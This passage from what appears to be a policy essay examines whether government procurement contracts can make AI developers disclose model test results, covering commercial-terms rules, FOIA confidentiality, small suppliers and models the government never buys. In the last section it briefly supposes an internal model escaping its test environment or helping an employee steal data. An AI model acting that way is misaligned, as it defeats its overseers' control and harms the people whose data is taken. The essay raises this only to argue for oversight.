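An integrator is in a much weaker position. The agency's spending gives it the most influence over this firm, which has the least evidence to provide. If the integrator has $10 million in yearly revenue and $2 million of that comes from the claims assistant, the agency accounts for a fifth of its business. The integrator may sign almost anything, including a promise to deliver a report that it can't get.

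### Reasons to sell besides the money

Developers seem to value federal work for more than the money. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies a year of access to their chatbots for $1, presumably to gain users, later contracts and prestige. Classified work also gives a developer experience and security clearances that its rivals may lack.

In her article on Order 14409, Tillipman argues that the government could use procurement to make its voluntary testing framework compulsory in practice. An agency could give bidders extra credit if their model has been tested under the framework. Once most bidders take part, it could refuse to consider the others. Agencies have good reason to do this because few of them can test a frontier model themselves, and no official wants to be responsible for choosing a model that causes a major cyber incident.

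Other buyers may then copy the requirement. Tillipman's best example is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers had to document how accessible their products were. Other governments and large companies began to ask for the same documentation, and many suppliers found it cheaper to make one accessible product than maintain two versions.

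A test report could spread the same way. If the benefits agency persuaded the developer to report failures by type of document, hospitals and insurers that process scanned letters would want the report too. But accessibility claims were easier to check, because any buyer could try the product with a screen reader, while few could repeat a developer's cyber tests.

California is trying to use this kind of influence. In the order that created the state's supplier certifications, Governor Newsom called public procurement "one of the most powerful tools" governments have to shape markets, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026).

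### The preference for ordinary commercial terms

Since the 1990s, Congress has told agencies to prefer products already sold commercially. When agencies buy these products, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) steers them towards the terms that other customers accept. To add terms inconsistent with normal commercial practice, an agency generally needs an approved waiver or a statute that requires those terms. A 2026 OMB memo pushed agencies further towards commercial buying (Morgan Lewis, *GovCon Update*, 2026).

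Developers commonly publish system cards, so an agency can ask for one without departing from normal practice. But developers don't usually give customers their full test results. The benefits agency would probably need a waiver to require them, and a contracting officer with a backlog might not ask for it.

A general law could remove this obstacle. If Congress required developers to prepare a detailed report on each model, the report would exist before any agency asked for it, and developers would soon hand it over as a normal practice. Congress could also require agencies to obtain the report, which would satisfy the FAR's exception for terms that a statute requires.

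Extra contract terms cost small suppliers the most relative to the size of their orders. Suppose the clause adds $150,000 a year in legal work, record-keeping and negotiations with the developer. That is 7.5% of a $2 million order but only 0.075% of a $200 million one. Tillipman expected the non-negotiable terms in GSA's March draft to burden small and mid-sized AI companies most, because large ones have whole divisions for government sales.

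A strict clause could also leave the agency with too few bids. If only one of four developers agreed to release its full results, every integrator that built on the other three would be ineligible. Those integrators could protest that the clause was "unduly restrictive of competition". The agency can avoid this by scoring bidders on what they disclose, so that a firm whose developer refuses loses points but can still compete.

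### Keeping the results confidential

Developers worry that a rival will use the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, to get information they give an agency. The Act's fourth exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Unpublished test results should qualify if the agency promises in writing to protect them. Officials who release trade secrets without legal authority can also face criminal charges.

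A separate law protects both winning and losing bids from records requests, except for anything the agency incorporates into the contract. The benefits agency might want to attach the developer's test report to the contract so that it can enforce the figures, but the report would then lose this protection and depend on the fourth exemption alone.

These protections should make a developer more willing to share the finding about long scans with the agency. They also make it very hard for a disability claimant to get that finding, even if the assistant misread the claimant's own scanned letter. A contract is better for informing the buyer, but a law can require developers to give everyone else at least a summary.

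### Procurement as governance

Scholars who favour governing AI through purchases point out that agencies make policy when they buy it. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that choices built into a machine-learning system, such as how many false fraud accusations to tolerate, are policy choices. Agencies often leave these choices to suppliers because the purchase looks technical. On this view, the solicitation is the best stage for officials, experts and the public to debate them, because the agency can still change them. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar case, calling procurement "the first line of defense" for responsible public-sector AI.

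The case of MiDAS, the software Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud, supports using purchase contracts. A general law on frontier models would not have applied to MiDAS, but a state official could have refused to accept the software until someone had checked its fraud findings.

Others defend presidential orders to contractors. The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President’s Procurement Power* (2024) sets out the view of Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, that these orders remain a broad and important tool despite sceptical judges. Presidents of both parties have used them when Congress would not act.

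Tillipman is the sharpest critic of regulating AI by contract, although she wants agencies to have strong testing and exit rights. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she calls this approach "flexible yet profoundly inadequate" for questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and the public may never see it. OpenAI revised its Pentagon terms within days after a public backlash, and its chief executive announced the changes on social media. If the government breaks a contract term, the supplier typically has to keep working and seek compensation later, after the harm has happened.

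Her criticism applies less to the claims assistant. The benefits agency is asking about a product it will use itself, and Congress has already decided who is entitled to disability payments. A contract is a sensible way to find out whether the assistant applies those rules correctly. But it is poorly suited to deciding how much risk of a biological attack the public should accept from a model, because most of the people at risk are not parties to the purchase, and one agency's lawyers would be deciding for all of them.

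### Models the government never buys

A purchase contract doesn't bind a developer that sells nothing to the government. A company might offer a model only to consumers, or publish its weights for anyone to download. An attacker could use that model against the benefits agency's network, and the agency would have no contract under which to request the model's cyber test results.

An ordinary purchase contract also cannot cover models that a developer uses only internally. A developer may use its strongest model for months to write code and do research before it releases anything similar. If that model escaped its test environment or helped an employee steal data, the harm would be the same whether or not any agency was a customer. SB 53's confidential summaries on internal use cover such models, at least for large developers.

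The government could refuse to buy anything from a developer that does not disclose its tests on internal models. The Eleventh Circuit would ask whether the agency needs those results, and a benefits agency could not easily show that it needs results for a model it can't use. Congress could authorise the condition, much as it barred agencies from contracting with companies convicted of certain air pollution crimes. Even then, a developer could avoid the duty by giving up its federal sales.
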